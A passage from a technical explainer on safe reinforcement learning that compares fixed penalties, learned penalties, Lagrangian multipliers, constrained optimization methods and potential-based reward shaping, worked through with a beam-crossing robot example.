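The task with two exits also rules out a weaker reading of the claim, that a milder penalty fails for at least some task rewards in the range. If the safe exit can be worth anything from 0 to 1, any negative reward at the unsafe exit is enough in every case, yet the formula still gives −1.

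Later versions of the work are more cautious. A poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues uses the name "Minmax penalty" for the smallest penalty that works, and treats $\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}}$ only as a lower bound on the corresponding reward. It also states that estimating the smallest penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, propose a simple way to learn a penalty during training. Their abstract claims that the method works with any base algorithm, adds no settings to tune and leads to safe policies in their experiments, but it does not claim that the learned penalty is the smallest one that works.

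The error in the theorem does not make the final policy less safe, because a penalty that is too large still makes the best policy safe. It does harm training, because every unnecessary increase in the penalty raises the break-even rate.

### Learning the penalty during training

Computing $D$ and $C$ would require knowing how every policy behaves in every state. The practical algorithm in *ROSARL* uses the critic's value estimates instead. It keeps a record of the lowest and highest reward and the lowest and highest value estimate so far, and all four start at zero. After each step it updates the records and calculates

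$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\{R_{\text{MIN}},\; V_{\text{MIN}} - V_{\text{MAX}}\}$$

The algorithm sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest value estimates, and this penalty replaces the environment's reward when the agent enters an unsafe state. The reasoning is that $R_{\text{MIN}}D$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}D$ are the lowest and highest returns an agent could have, so the difference can stand in for $(R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})D$. The algorithm treats $C$ as 1. In an environment with chance events, accidents lower the value estimates, which increases the penalty. The 2026 algorithm also uses this difference.

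The penalty starts small, which helps an unskilled agent, but a calculation on the beam suggests that it may not stay small. Suppose the robot's worst position leads to a fall with probability $q$ and to a successful crossing otherwise, the highest value is 10, and the critic is accurate. The worst position is worth $10(1-q) - qP$, so the gap between the highest and lowest values is $10q + qP$. The penalty stops growing when it equals this gap, at

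$$P = \frac{10q}{1-q}$$

This penalty is 10 if the worst position leads to a fall 50% of the time, 90 if it leads to one 90% of the time, and 990 at 99%. The break-even success rate is then exactly $q$. An untrained robot may be almost certain to fall from some positions. Because the algorithm keeps the lowest value it has recorded, the penalty does not shrink when the robot later learns to recover from those positions. An accurate critic early in training could therefore produce a penalty large enough to cause stalling.

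The penalty remained modest in the researchers' first experiment, in which an agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. A random action replaced the agent's chosen one on a quarter of moves. The researchers tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 and then let the agent learn its own. Small penalties led to policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty fell between these extremes and gave a low failure rate with a moderate training time.

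They also varied how often the random action occurred, from never to half of the time. The learned penalties ranged from about 1 to 3 and increased with the randomness. The failure rate also rose, because the agent started next to the lava and no policy could prevent every slip into it.

The researchers ran their main test in Safety Gym, where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards. They changed the task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and compared it with ordinary TRPO and two constrained algorithms, with ten runs of each. The three comparison algorithms earned high returns but kept colliding. With the learned penalty, the robot collided much less often and still learned to reach the goal, although its returns were lower. In a simpler task with a single large hazard, random actions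 made little difference to the robot's failure rate or returns.

These results are good evidence that the method reduces collisions, but they do not test whether it prevents stalling. The robot earned reward for moving towards the goal, so it could learn before its first success. The additional comparison with the constrained algorithms also provides little evidence. It limited their expected cost to 25 per episode, but a single collision ended the episode, so the cost could hardly reach that level. The main experiment was a fairer test because it used a limit of 0.

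The method did less well on the original version of the task, in which a collision does not end the episode. The penalty applied on every step the robot spent in a hazard. The robot still had a lower total cost than the three alternatives, but it got little task reward. The theory assumes that an agent fails at most once per episode. If a robot stays in a hazard for 20 steps, a penalty sized for one failure applies 20 times. Applying the penalty only when the robot enters a hazard would be closer to the theory, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues did not test this. They also point out that the method treats all failures as equally bad, and suggest using different weights for breaking a vase and hitting a baby.

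### When the harm comes later

In many tasks, the decisive mistake comes some time before the accident. For example, once a car is going too fast to stop in time, no action can prevent the collision. If the agent discounts later rewards, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the mistake even after discounting.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic environments. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable it happens within $H$ steps. After the failure, the agent receives $-C$ on every step for ever. (This $C$ is a penalty and has nothing to do with controllability.) A fatal action can earn at most $r_{\text{max}}$ on each of the first $H$ steps, and a safe one earns at least $r_{\text{min}}$ on every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the safe action is better if

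$$C > \frac{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{min}}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\text{max}}$$

If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the delay is ten steps, a discount factor of 0.99 requires a penalty of about 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty has to be 1,023 per step, or 2,046 as a single penalty, because the agent gives almost no weight to events ten steps away. A large penalty may therefore be a sign that the discount factor is too low for the task, and raising the discount factor would allow a smaller penalty.

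The researchers tested the method on four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without hitting its head on the ground. The algorithm calculated the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards it had seen so far. When the researchers instead fixed the penalty at different sizes, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations during training, but the robots learned the task more slowly. A penalty above the minimum can thus reduce accidents during training even when it does not improve the optimal policy, and an engineer training a robot on real hardware may want to accept a longer training time in exchange.

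Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for deterministic systems. If failure always occurs within some maximum time after it becomes unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and is the best of the safe policies. Raising the penalty further does not change the optimal policy, but they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice because a larger one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

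### Large numbers and noisy updates

The numerical problems come from the spread of returns. An attempt at the beam earns $R$ with probability $p$ and loses $P$ otherwise, so the standard deviation of its return is

$$(P + R)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If each episode ends in either a reward of 10 or a penalty, with equal probability, the standard deviation of the return is 10 for a penalty of 10 and 505 for a penalty of 1,000. The critic's squared errors are then about 2,550 times as large, and a learning rate that suits the smaller penalty may produce far too large updates with the larger one.

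An improvement in balance is as easy to detect with the larger penalty as with the smaller one, because the benefit of avoiding a fall grows along with the standard deviation of the return. Raising the success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 to the average return with the smaller penalty and 10.1 with the larger one, which is 2% of the standard deviation in both cases. Smaller rewards, however, become harder to detect. If a smoother gait earned an extra 1, this would be a tenth of the standard deviation with the smaller penalty and about a five-hundredth with the larger one. With the larger penalty, the algorithm would therefore need roughly 2,550 times as many episodes to detect the difference equally well.

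The problem continues after the robot becomes skilled, because the same policy can have very different average returns from one batch to the next. At a success rate of 99.5%, a batch of 100 crossings has a 61% chance of containing no fall, in which case the average return is 10. With a penalty of 1,000, a single fall lowers the average to −0.1.

Several standard techniques bring large numbers into a range that a neural network can handle, but some of them also change the task. The simplest is *reward clipping*, which DeepMind's early Atari-playing agents used so that one learning rate would suit many games. It replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. On the beam, the reward for crossing drops from 10 to 1, and the penalty for falling drops from 100 to 1. This lowers the break-even success rate from 0.909 to 0.50. A robot that crosses 60% of the time would learn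 to keep attempting the beam, although each attempt loses 34 on average under the engineer's original scoring. Clipping would also reduce a penalty of 1,000 to 1, so the engineer's choice among penalties larger than 1 would make no difference.

PopArt, a method DeepMind researchers published in 2016, rescales the critic's training targets rather than the rewards. It tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the critic on each target after subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sigma$. When $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, it adjusts the weights of the last layer so that the critic's predictions in the original units stay the same.

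Normalization doesn't change the break-even success rate on the beam, though the normalized values can look identical to clipped ones. If the critic trains only on attempts, with a 50% success rate and a penalty of 100, the mean is −45 and the standard deviation is 55. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns a crossing into +1 and a fall into −1. Standing still, which is worth 0, becomes 0.82 on the same scale, so the break-even rate is still 0.909.

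DreamerV3, an algorithm that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a compression called *symlog*:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(1 + |x|)$$

The symlog function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large ones, so that 10 becomes 2.40 and −100 becomes −4.62. Applying it directly to the rewards would lower the break-even rate to 0.66. The published version of DreamerV3 avoids this when it predicts rewards and returns. Its network assigns probabilities to a set of possible values, which are spaced more widely as they get larger, and uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average in the original units.

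| Treatment of the beam rewards | Crossing | Fall | Standing still | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −100 | 0 | 0.909 |
| Division by 100 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0.909 |
| Clipping | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| PopArt, at 50% success | 1 | −1 | 0.82 | 0.909 |
| Symlog applied to the rewards | 2.40 | −4.62 | 0 | 0.66 |

Dividing every reward by the same constant is safe and often sufficient. Subtracting a constant from every reward is riskier because it can encourage the agent to end episodes early. Methods that preserve the break-even rate cannot prevent stalling, since an unskilled robot still earns more by standing still. They also leave the smoother gait's extra reward just as small relative to the spread.

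### When no size works

Sometimes every penalty size gives a poor result. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of many penalty sizes in SafeLife, a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The penalty was for side effects, meaning damage to patterns that were not part of the task.

In a task where the agent had to remove certain patterns, the exact penalty weight made little difference to performance or safety below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to near zero only at still higher weights. At the weights in between, the agent did badly on both performance and safety. This is what one would expect if the agent gave up the task before it found a careful way to do it.

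The other two tasks had no good setting either. When agents had to create patterns, they could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Every agent did worse on a combined score than one that took no action. When agents had to find an exit, larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial at every penalty size. The agents never reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. Changing the penalty could not fix this, so the agents needed a better way to learn the difference.

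Massiani and colleagues show that when the engineer is willing to accept some risk, even the ideal fixed penalty may fail to single out the right policy. On the beam, for example, the best policy under a limit of one fall per hundred crossings is to choose between the gaits by coin toss, but no penalty reliably leads to it. With a penalty below 90, the robot does best by always using the quick gait, and it falls twice as often as the limit allows. Above 90, it does best by always using the slow gait, and it gives up reward it could have earned within the limit. At exactly 90, both gaits and every mixture of them average 8, so the penalty does not steer the learning algorithm toward the coin toss.

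## Replacing the fixed penalty with a limit

No fixed penalty will lead the beam robot to choose between its two gaits by coin toss, but a penalty that keeps changing can. The engineer sets a limit of one fall per hundred crossings, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for a fall until the robot meets that limit. Stalling is still a danger because the penalty rises fastest at the start of training, when the robot falls most.

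### A weight that follows the cost

Most of these methods start from the *Lagrangian*, which combines the expected return $J_r$, the expected cost $J_c$ and the limit $d$ in one quantity:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost and is never negative. For the policy, it works like an ordinary penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, so on the beam it is the penalty for a fall. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm improves the policy and then updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

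$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations that rises when cost is above the limit and can decrease when the policy is safer than required. For the skilled beam robot, the multiplier rises past 90, the robot switches to the slow gait, and the multiplier drops again. The average can settle at one fall per hundred crossings while the robot keeps switching gaits, the same kind of swing that Müller and colleagues observed.

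Solving directly for the best multiplier would make the swings worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to its highest allowed value as soon as cost exceeds the limit. Adding a quadratic term in the multiplier makes the rise gradual.

### The first updates on the beam

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the robot attempts a crossing in every episode and falls in half of them. Each update follows a batch of 100 episodes. The expected cost is 0.5 and the limit is 0.01, so each update raises the multiplier by 0.49.

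At first, falls have almost no effect on the return, and the robot keeps trying to cross. The break-even success rate is $\lambda/(\lambda + 10)$, which reaches 50% when the multiplier $\lambda$ reaches 10. This happens at update 21, after 2,100 attempts and about 1,050 falls. If practice hasn't lifted the success rate above 50% by then, standing still becomes the better choice.

The policy takes time to respond. If attempts decline linearly to zero over the next 20 updates, the falls push the multiplier up to about 15. Once the robot stands still, its cost is zero and each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.01, so the multiplier needs about 500 updates, or 50,000 episodes, to get back to 10. Reversing the increase from a single update in which the robot attempted every crossing takes 49 updates of standing still.

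Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier eventually comes down far enough to make crossing worthwhile again. But the robot has learned nothing in the meantime. Training also increases attempts only slowly when they are rare, so the multiplier may drop well below 10 before the robot returns to the beam. Falls then carry little penalty, so the robot falls often and the cycle can start again.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains such cycles in terms of control engineering. The multiplier adds up past errors, as an integral controller does, so it keeps rising after cost starts to fall and peaks only when cost returns to the limit. In one of the paper's runs, with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

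### Starting value, step size, cap and limit

A low starting multiplier lets an untrained robot practice with little penalty, but it also leads to early falls. If the beam robot's multiplier started at 90, an attempt with a 50% chance of success would lose 40 on average. The robot would probably stop trying at once, and the multiplier would take 8,000 updates without any attempts to drop to 10.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested several starting values for the plain multiplier and for its own method, which corrects violations more quickly. With the plain multiplier, high values often made the policy too cautious, while low ones could lead to long violations or oscillations. The paper's own method reached similar results from any starting value between 0.001 and 0.05, but at 0.1 it earned less reward and incurred less cost than the limit allowed. A multiplier of 0.1 would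 be far too low to matter on the beam, but it matters for the robots in *CSPO* because they can incur dozens of units of cost per episode. A multiplier that is right for one task can therefore be useless for another.

The step size controls how many violations happen before the multiplier is high enough. If the multiplier starts at zero and cost stays above the limit, the multiplier equals the step size times the total excess so far. Reaching 10 with a step size of 1 takes a total excess of 10, which is about 1,000 falls beyond the limit with 100 episodes per update. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 10,000. The smaller step also gives the robot 205 updates of practice instead of 21, which may be enough to raise its success rate before the multiplier gets that high. But it doesn't change the ratio of 49 to 1, because it slows the multiplier's rise and decline equally. Using a larger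 step only when the multiplier is declining would bring it down sooner, but the average cost could then settle above the limit.

Capping the multiplier bounds how long a stalled robot has to wait for it to fall. On the beam, the cap has to be at least 90, or a skilled robot will keep using the quick gait and violating the limit. But a cap of 100 could still leave a beginner stalled for 9,000 updates while the multiplier falls back to 10.

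*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a practical rule for choosing the cap in models that adapt to a task from recent episodes without changing their weights. The researchers ran trained models with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. The caps ranged from 1 in a small navigation task to 30 in two of the four robot tasks. During use, the multiplier peaked on average at 25% to 46% of the cap and then declined slowly. In most tasks, the peak came within the first three episodes.

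Because the rule relies on trained models, it may give a cap that is too high for training from scratch. A beam robot with a 99.5% success rate would keep crossing even at a multiplier of 1,000, so the rule would allow that value. A robot starting from scratch would need a 99% success rate for crossing to be worthwhile at that multiplier.

The limit itself has the largest effect on the ratio of rise to fall. The table assumes that half of all attempts fail and uses a step size of 1:

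| Limit on falls per episode | Rise per update while attempting | Drop per update while stalled | Idle updates needed to undo one rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A looser limit during early training would make stalls much shorter, which is one reason to tighten it on a schedule. Many benchmark experiments use a limit of 25, at which an agent with a cost of 50 raises the multiplier as fast as a stalled agent lowers it. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work with a limit close to zero.

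A limit per episode also restricts practice directly. If a robot falls in half of its attempts, it can attempt at most one crossing in every 50 episodes without exceeding the 1% limit, whichever algorithm is used. An engineer who needs more practice has to accept more falls or make each attempt safer.

### Slower and faster multipliers

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) change the multiplier $\lambda$ slowly so that the policy has time to adapt to each value. Their algorithm, RCPO, subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at every step. It updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. They prove that the process ends within the limit, provided that every local minimum of both the cost and the discounted cost the critic learns is within the limit. The proof does not guarantee a good return. Their example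 of a policy that meets the condition is a stalled robot that applies no torque.

The main RCPO experiment limited the average torque in the joints of six simulated robots to 25%. With a fixed weight of 0.1 or 100 on torque, the running robot HalfCheetah ended with a reward near zero. RCPO earned 1,547, with a torque of 26.7%, slightly above the limit. RCPO did poorly on Walker2d, ending with a reward of 592 and a torque of 25.2%. Training without any penalty led to a reward of 3,364 and a torque of 24.6%. Since that policy met the limit, a reward of at least 3,364 was achievable, and RCPO lost more than four fifths of the achievable reward. An early overshoot could explain the loss, but the final figures aren't enough to confirm this.

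Updating the multiplier slowly also delays protection. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs depend on updating it more slowly than the policy, so the agent may run many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an ICLR blog post, repeats the HalfCheetah experiment with PPO. With fixed multipliers of 10 and 100, the robot applied no torque and stood still. With a multiplier of 1, it still earned a reward of about 1,500, whereas in the original study 0.1 was enough to bring the reward to zero. The adaptive version worked only when the multiplier was updated faster than the policy, contrary to the theory. The adaptive result is weak evidence because the printed code appears to subtract the multiplier where the formula subtracts the limit, but the runs with fixed multipliers don't depend on that line.

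The PID Lagrangian of Stooke and colleagues makes the multiplier respond faster in both directions. If $\Delta_k$ is the excess cost at update $k$ and $I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\max(0,\, \Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})\}$$

The first term is proportional to the current excess cost, so it disappears when the excess does. The middle, integral term is the plain multiplier. The last, derivative term adds weight only while cost is rising, so it can act before a violation becomes large. $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strengths of the three terms, in that order.

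On the beam, with $K_P = 10$, $K_I = 1$ and no derivative term, the proportional term supplies 4.9 of the penalty while half the attempts fail, so the total reaches 10 after 11 updates instead of 21. If attempts again dwindle over 20 updates, the running sum ends at about 10.2. The total is then close to 10 as soon as the falls stop, so the long wait nearly disappears. The robot falls about half as many times before the turning point, but it also gets half as much practice by then, so faster control does not solve the beginner's problem.

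Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, which keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier and leaves the break-even success rate unchanged. Their 2020 experiments in Safety Gym showed smaller oscillations and the best results at the time. In a comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, the PID version scored 2,798 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,841 for the plain multiplier, but only 6.4 on the navigation task PointGoal, compared with 21.8. Its cost on PointGoal was about 25, which is the limit, so the robot had not just stopped moving. The controller may need different constants for each kind of task.

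*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the control approach with a component that estimates and cancels disturbances, and treats the plain and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies networks that produce a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network could assign a high multiplier to leaning over the edge of the beam and a low one to standing upright. But it may also raise the multiplier in safe states near a hazard, which makes oscillations worse. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise training.

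### Steps that respect the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, works out a new weight at every update instead of carrying one over. It looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + a^\top\Delta\theta \le 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta \le \delta$$

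Here $g$ and $a$ are the directions in which return and cost rise fastest, and $c$ is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a parameter change alters the action probabilities, and $\delta$ limits how much those probabilities can change in one update. If no update this small can bring cost within the limit, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which reduces cost and ignores reward.

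The untrained beam robot would start with recovery steps, which would push it towards standing still even sooner than a multiplier that starts at zero. But recovery ends once the robot falls in no more than 1% of episodes. The reward then counts again immediately, without 49 idle updates for every bad one. A robot with a 50% success rate could keep making about one attempt per 50 episodes, although 1,000 attempts would take 50,000 episodes.

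CPO relies on local approximations and noisy estimates, so its policies can still exceed the limit. Belouadah and colleagues tested it with a limit of 25, and its final cost was 19.6 on Ant (a four-legged runner), but 26.9 on PointGoal and 33.3 on CarButton. In the first Safety Gym comparison, in 2019, simpler multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

### Penalties that grow near the limit

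Another group of methods uses no multiplier and bases the penalty on the current excess, $x = J_c - d$. The penalty can be zero within the limit and proportional to $x$ beyond it, as in the 2022 algorithm P3O. In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a smoother version called IP3O:

$$\text{penalty} = \kappa \times \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

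Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small reward for staying safe. This reward never exceeds $\kappa\alpha$, so the agent gains little by becoming much safer than necessary. The weight on one more unit of cost is $\kappa$ above the limit and $\kappa e^{x/\alpha}$ below it.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O with a limit of 25 in three sets of tasks, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 for running robots, 0.1 for navigation and 1.0 for the third set. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in the first and third sets. In navigation, it had slightly more than the best method, because the low $\alpha$ allowed frequent violations and higher reward. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 for two running robots, reward and violations both increased. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 did not clearly improve safety.

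These settings would not suit the beam. The theory requires $\kappa$ to be at least as large as the multiplier at the best policy, which is 90 for the two gaits. A beginner would need a 90% success rate from the first update, just as with a fixed penalty of 90. After the robot stalls, $x$ is −0.01, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5 the weight on a fall is still 98% of $\kappa$, so the robot has no reason to start again. An $\alpha$ of 0.002 would reduce the weight to less than 1% of $\kappa$. With a limit of 25, any $\alpha$ used in the experiments makes the weight negligible at zero cost.

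The same calculation casts doubt on the paper's theorem that any sufficiently large $\kappa$ leads to a solution of the original constrained problem. But if $\kappa$ is twice the required value and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the penalty favours a cost about 0.35 below the limit. That margin is small when the limit is 25, but on the beam it is far larger than the limit itself, so the robot would always choose the slow gait.

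A quadratic penalty is even harsher early in training. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use one to train agents that cover as many different states as possible within a constraint. They prefer it to a multiplier partly because it avoids delayed updates, and prove that the final policy itself comes close to meeting the constraint. If the penalty is $\beta x^2$, where $x$ is the excess over the limit, the weight on cost is $2\beta x$, which falls to zero at the limit. To keep the beam robot's excess to 0.001 when the required weight is 90, $\beta$ would have to be 45,000. The weight on a fall would then be about 44,000 while half the attempts fail.

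### Corrections that depend on sensitivity

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the plain multiplier for long-term control and adds a temporary correction during a violation. The weight on cost becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, x)}{\lVert\nabla x\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\nabla x$ shows how cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If cost responds weakly, a larger push is needed. If it responds strongly, a smaller one avoids overshooting. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the excess that the correction tries to remove in one update.

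Suppose the correction worked as intended on the beam, with $\alpha$ at 0.3. The excess would shrink from 0.49 to about 0.014 in ten updates, during which a multiplier with a step size of 1 would rise to only 1.6. Once cost was within the limit, the correction would vanish and the break-even success rate would be 14%. A robot with a 50% success rate would therefore gain, on average, from each attempt. But it could attempt only about one crossing per 50 episodes, because any more would bring back the correction.

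The researchers tested CSPO on nine robot tasks with a limit of 25, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. They set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running. In the table, the first number is the average number of 20,000-step epochs an algorithm needed to return to the limit after a violation, and the second is the number of epochs in violation. APPO is a similar method whose quadratic correction does not depend on sensitivity.

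| Task | CSPO | Plain multiplier | PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 / 66 | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 | 4.1 / 116 |
| PointButton | 3.7 / 104 | 5.1 / 83 | 5.0 / 125 | 5.2 / 145 |
| CarButton | 4.5 / 116 | 11.8 / 214 | 12.3 / 108 | 5.0 / 142 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 | 4.6 / 139 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 40 | 26.3 / 110 | 9.3 / 118 | 3.2 / 84 |

CSPO recovered faster than the plain multiplier in all nine tasks, but this did not always mean fewer violations, for example in PointButton. It also earned the highest return within the limit in all four navigation tasks, including 23.8 on PointGoal. On HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, while the PID version earned 2,798 and also met the limit.

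The researchers measured how often each algorithm violated the limit only after the first 30% of training, so these results provide little evidence about the early period, when an unskilled robot causes the most harm. They also propose setting $\alpha$ automatically to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. This controlled cost about as well as the fixed values did, but it didn't consistently improve reward. On the beam, the excess starts at 49 times the limit, so $\alpha$ would start at 1, the strongest possible correction.

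### Keeping count within an episode

The methods described so far react to average cost. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) instead adds the cost accumulated so far in an episode to the agent's state. The agent receives no penalty until an episode's cost exceeds the limit, and then the penalty is $\lambda$ times the episode's entire cost. Because the agent can see how close it is to the limit, it can take a risk early in the episode and become more careful later.

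The worked example has a cost limit of 4 and three routes. Two earn 8 with a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 with a cost of 3. A penalty on all cost makes the third route better only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. A penalty only on episodes over the limit needs a $\lambda$ above 1, because the third route then incurs no penalty. In tests that varied $\lambda$ in small steps, the required values were 2.6 and 1.1. Both penalties led to the same policy, which had to choose each route at least 10% of the time and earned 4 on average. Neither found the best mixture within the limit on average cost, which would earn 5.5.

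The approach offers no such advantage on the beam, where a single fall exceeds the limit of 0.01 and incurs the penalty. It is more useful when the limit allows some cost in each episode. With a limit of 25, a robot could learn from 25 brief contacts with a hazard without a penalty, but the next contact would trigger a penalty for all 26. Another version in the paper removes this jump by penalizing only the cost above the limit.

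In their version for discrete actions, Jiang and colleagues start with a chosen penalty and multiply it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit, down to a minimum. Lowering a stalled beam robot's penalty from 90 to 10 would take 43 such reductions, compared with 8,000 updates for a multiplier with a step size of 1. However, the penalty never rises, so the method can't correct a starting value that is too low. In their grid world, fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 10 worked well, but a penalty of 0.001 gave almost the same result as no penalty.

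## Adding rewards that guide the agent

An engineer can also leave the penalty for a fall unchanged and add rewards that make attempts more attractive or more instructive. *Reward shaping* adds reward for intermediate behaviour, such as each step along the beam. An *exploration bonus* rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it. Both can go wrong by changing which behaviour earns the most reward. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, because the loop let it collect the shaping reward repeatedly.

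### Shaping that cancels out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule such loops out. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A loop no longer pays, because the agent gives back on the way down what it gained on the way up. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment. They also proved that no other form of added reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

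Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the sum for an episode that ends after $N$ moves. Each state along the way contributes $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when the agent arrives and $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it leaves. These terms cancel, so only the two ends remain:

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions can't change the potential of the starting state, $\Phi(s_0)$, but they affect the potential of the final state because they affect where the episode ends. Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

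The table shows what happens on the beam with a potential of 20 for each completed step, a penalty of 100 for a fall and no discounting. In the last column, the engineer has forgotten to set the final potential to zero.

| Episode | Shaping before the last move | Shaping on the last move | Reward or penalty | Return | Return without the zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the beam | +180 | −180 | +10 | 10 | 210 |
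| Falls after six steps | +120 | −120 | −100 | −100 | 20 |
| Stops after six steps until time runs out | +120 | −120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Stands still at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the potential is not set to zero when an episode ends, the robot scores better by walking six steps and falling off than by standing still. Cancelling only the last shaping reward, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not solve the problem, because the robot keeps the 120 it has already collected. Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are not set to zero, the agent prefers the exit with no reward at any discount factor above about 0.1.

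### A head start, but the same odds

Correct shaping adds the same constant to the returns for crossing, falling and standing still, so the break-even success rate on the beam stays at 0.909. For a robot that succeeds 30% of the time, the average return from attempting to cross is still 67 lower than the return from standing still. Shaping can help such a robot only by helping it improve faster.

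Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how it does this. A *Q-value* is an estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state and acting well afterwards. In Q-learning, the agent compares each estimate with what it has just experienced and corrects it by a fraction of the difference. With shaping, that difference is

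$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

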